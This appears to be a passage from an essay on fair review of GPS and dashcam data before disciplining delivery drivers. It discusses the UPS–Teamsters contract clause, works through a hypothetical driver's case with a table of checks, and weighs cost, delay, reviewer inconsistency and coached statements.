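UPS, the American parcel company, tracks its delivery vehicles closely, but its national contract with the drivers' union, the Teamsters, limits how it can use tracking data to discipline drivers. UPS may not dismiss a driver solely on information from GPS or a system that replaces it, unless the driver was dishonest, which the contract defines as intending to defraud the company. For other offences that warrant dismissal, UPS must confirm the violation by direct observation or other corroborating evidence.

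The rule lets the employer keep the data but limits how the employer can use them. It covers only dismissal, so an employer could still issue a warning based on tracking data alone. The exception for dishonesty also gives managers a motive to describe a mistake as a lie. A driver who recorded a delivery at the wrong time may have been careless or cheating, and the dispute then depends on his intent, which GPS can't show.

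There seems to be no published comparison of dismissals with and without such a clause, so its effect is uncertain. The effect probably depends heavily on the grievance procedure, in which the union can make UPS defend its evidence. A company without a union could copy the clause into its handbook, but its drivers would have nobody to enforce it.

Corroboration also doesn't guarantee an explanation. A supervisor who rides with the delivery driver next week can see whether she brakes gently, but not why she braked hard last month. The UPS rule protects drivers best against false records, and the airline arrangement is better for finding out why something happened.

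### The delivery driver's case, reviewed properly

When the delivery driver's score falls to 80, her employer sends her the seven flags and the clips and tells her the meeting could lead to a warning. She keeps her shifts and her pay. As soon as she mentions the brakes, the workshop takes the van off the road, because a possible brake fault is urgent whoever is to blame for the flags.

The supervisor who received the driver's brake report can't be the reviewer, since he has his own conduct to defend. A manager from another depot hears the case instead. She has the times, places and unlabelled clips, but not the score. She asks the driver to describe the week in her own words, then asks how many of the five stops happened near the school, which nobody has asked before. The driver thinks it was three or four.

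The reviewer then checks each claim. Suppose she finds the following:

| Claim | Who checks it | What they find | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "phone" was a scanner | The reviewer, using the footage and the scanner's log | A parcel scan within a second of each flag | Both phone flags go, and the score rises to 90 |
| Children ran out | The reviewer, using the tracker and road-facing footage | Three stops near the school, with children visible in two; the third clip is gone | Two braking flags go, and the score rises to 94 |
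| She reported faulty brakes | The reviewer, using the maintenance log | Her report, dated before the first flag | A separate inquiry into why the van stayed in use |
| The brakes were faulty | A mechanic who didn't handle the report | A fault that can make the brakes grab | A repair, but no proof that it caused a particular stop |
| The route left no time to park | A planner who rides along for a morning | Drivers routinely scan while rolling | A new schedule and a rule about scanning |

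Three braking flags remain. One is from the school but has no footage. The other two are from elsewhere, and the evidence about them is mixed. The driver says the brakes grabbed, and the mechanic says that's possible, but a colleague who drove the van that week noticed nothing.

The reviewer can't tell whether careless driving or faulty brakes caused the three flags, and she can say so. The employer should have to show that the driver was at fault before penalising her, so the reviewer doesn't count the flags against the driver. The employer should still repair the brakes, because the driver may be right. Managers can accept this whether they believe the driver or suspend judgement. The reviewer records the flags as unexplained, and nobody may later cite them as proof of careless driving. The missing clip can't count against the driver either, because her employer controlled it.

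The driver gets no warning, but the reviewer tells her to scan only when parked, now that the schedule allows it, and explains that doing it again could lead to a warning. The reviewer also sends her the reasons for the decision in writing, with the name of someone who can look at the case again. The supervisor who sent the van out gets a hearing too, because he may have an explanation.

The same review could have gone against her. If the scanner's log had shown no scans and the footage had shown a lit phone, both phone flags would have stood. Without the two justified stops, her score would still have been 84, one point below the threshold. The reviewer should decide whether using a phone at the wheel deserves a warning instead of arguing about that point. It probably does, and neither the children nor the brakes would excuse it.

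### Cost, delay, inconsistency and coached accounts

Hearings can pay for themselves when dismissal is at stake, although employers will object to the expense. Suppose a hearing costs £50, including the driver's time, and replacing a dismissed driver costs £3,000. The employer breaks even if one hearing in sixty prevents a mistaken dismissal, before counting what the driver would have lost or the collision that bad brakes might have caused. A reminder about seat belts doesn't justify the cost of a hearing, so a message with a chance to reply is enough. A firm with ten drivers may have no independent manager, but it could exchange reviewers with another small firm or pay an outsider for the few serious cases.

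Delay is a stronger objection when a driver may be dangerous. If footage seems to show someone asleep at the wheel, the employer can't let him drive for another week while it arranges a meeting. It can take him off the road immediately on full pay, or give him other work, and decide about discipline later. Paying him also gives the employer a reason to hurry. The meeting should happen within days, before the driver forgets the details.

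Reviewers will also treat similar drivers differently. An employer can measure this by giving all its reviewers the same ten old cases and comparing their decisions, and the EDPS checklist recommends recording how often they disagree. If one reviewer excuses every scanner case and another excuses none, the employer probably hasn't set a rule. Some disagreement will remain after it sets one, because reviewers will weigh drivers' reasons differently.

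Finally, colleagues will tell drivers which excuses work, union representatives will prepare them, and language models will write their statements. Some of this help is useful, because a nervous driver may forget to mention faulty brakes until a representative reminds her. Coaching becomes a problem when reviewers believe an account because it is told well. Reviewers should therefore check the details of every account, whether it is persuasive or clumsy. If a driver says she was scanning a parcel, the log will show whether she was, however well she was coached. Claims that no record can confirm, such as a child running out on a street with no footage, remain open to abuse. An employer that gives drivers the benefit of the doubt will sometimes excuse a liar, but it can limit the damage by noting where such claims recur and making sure that vans on those streets have working cameras.
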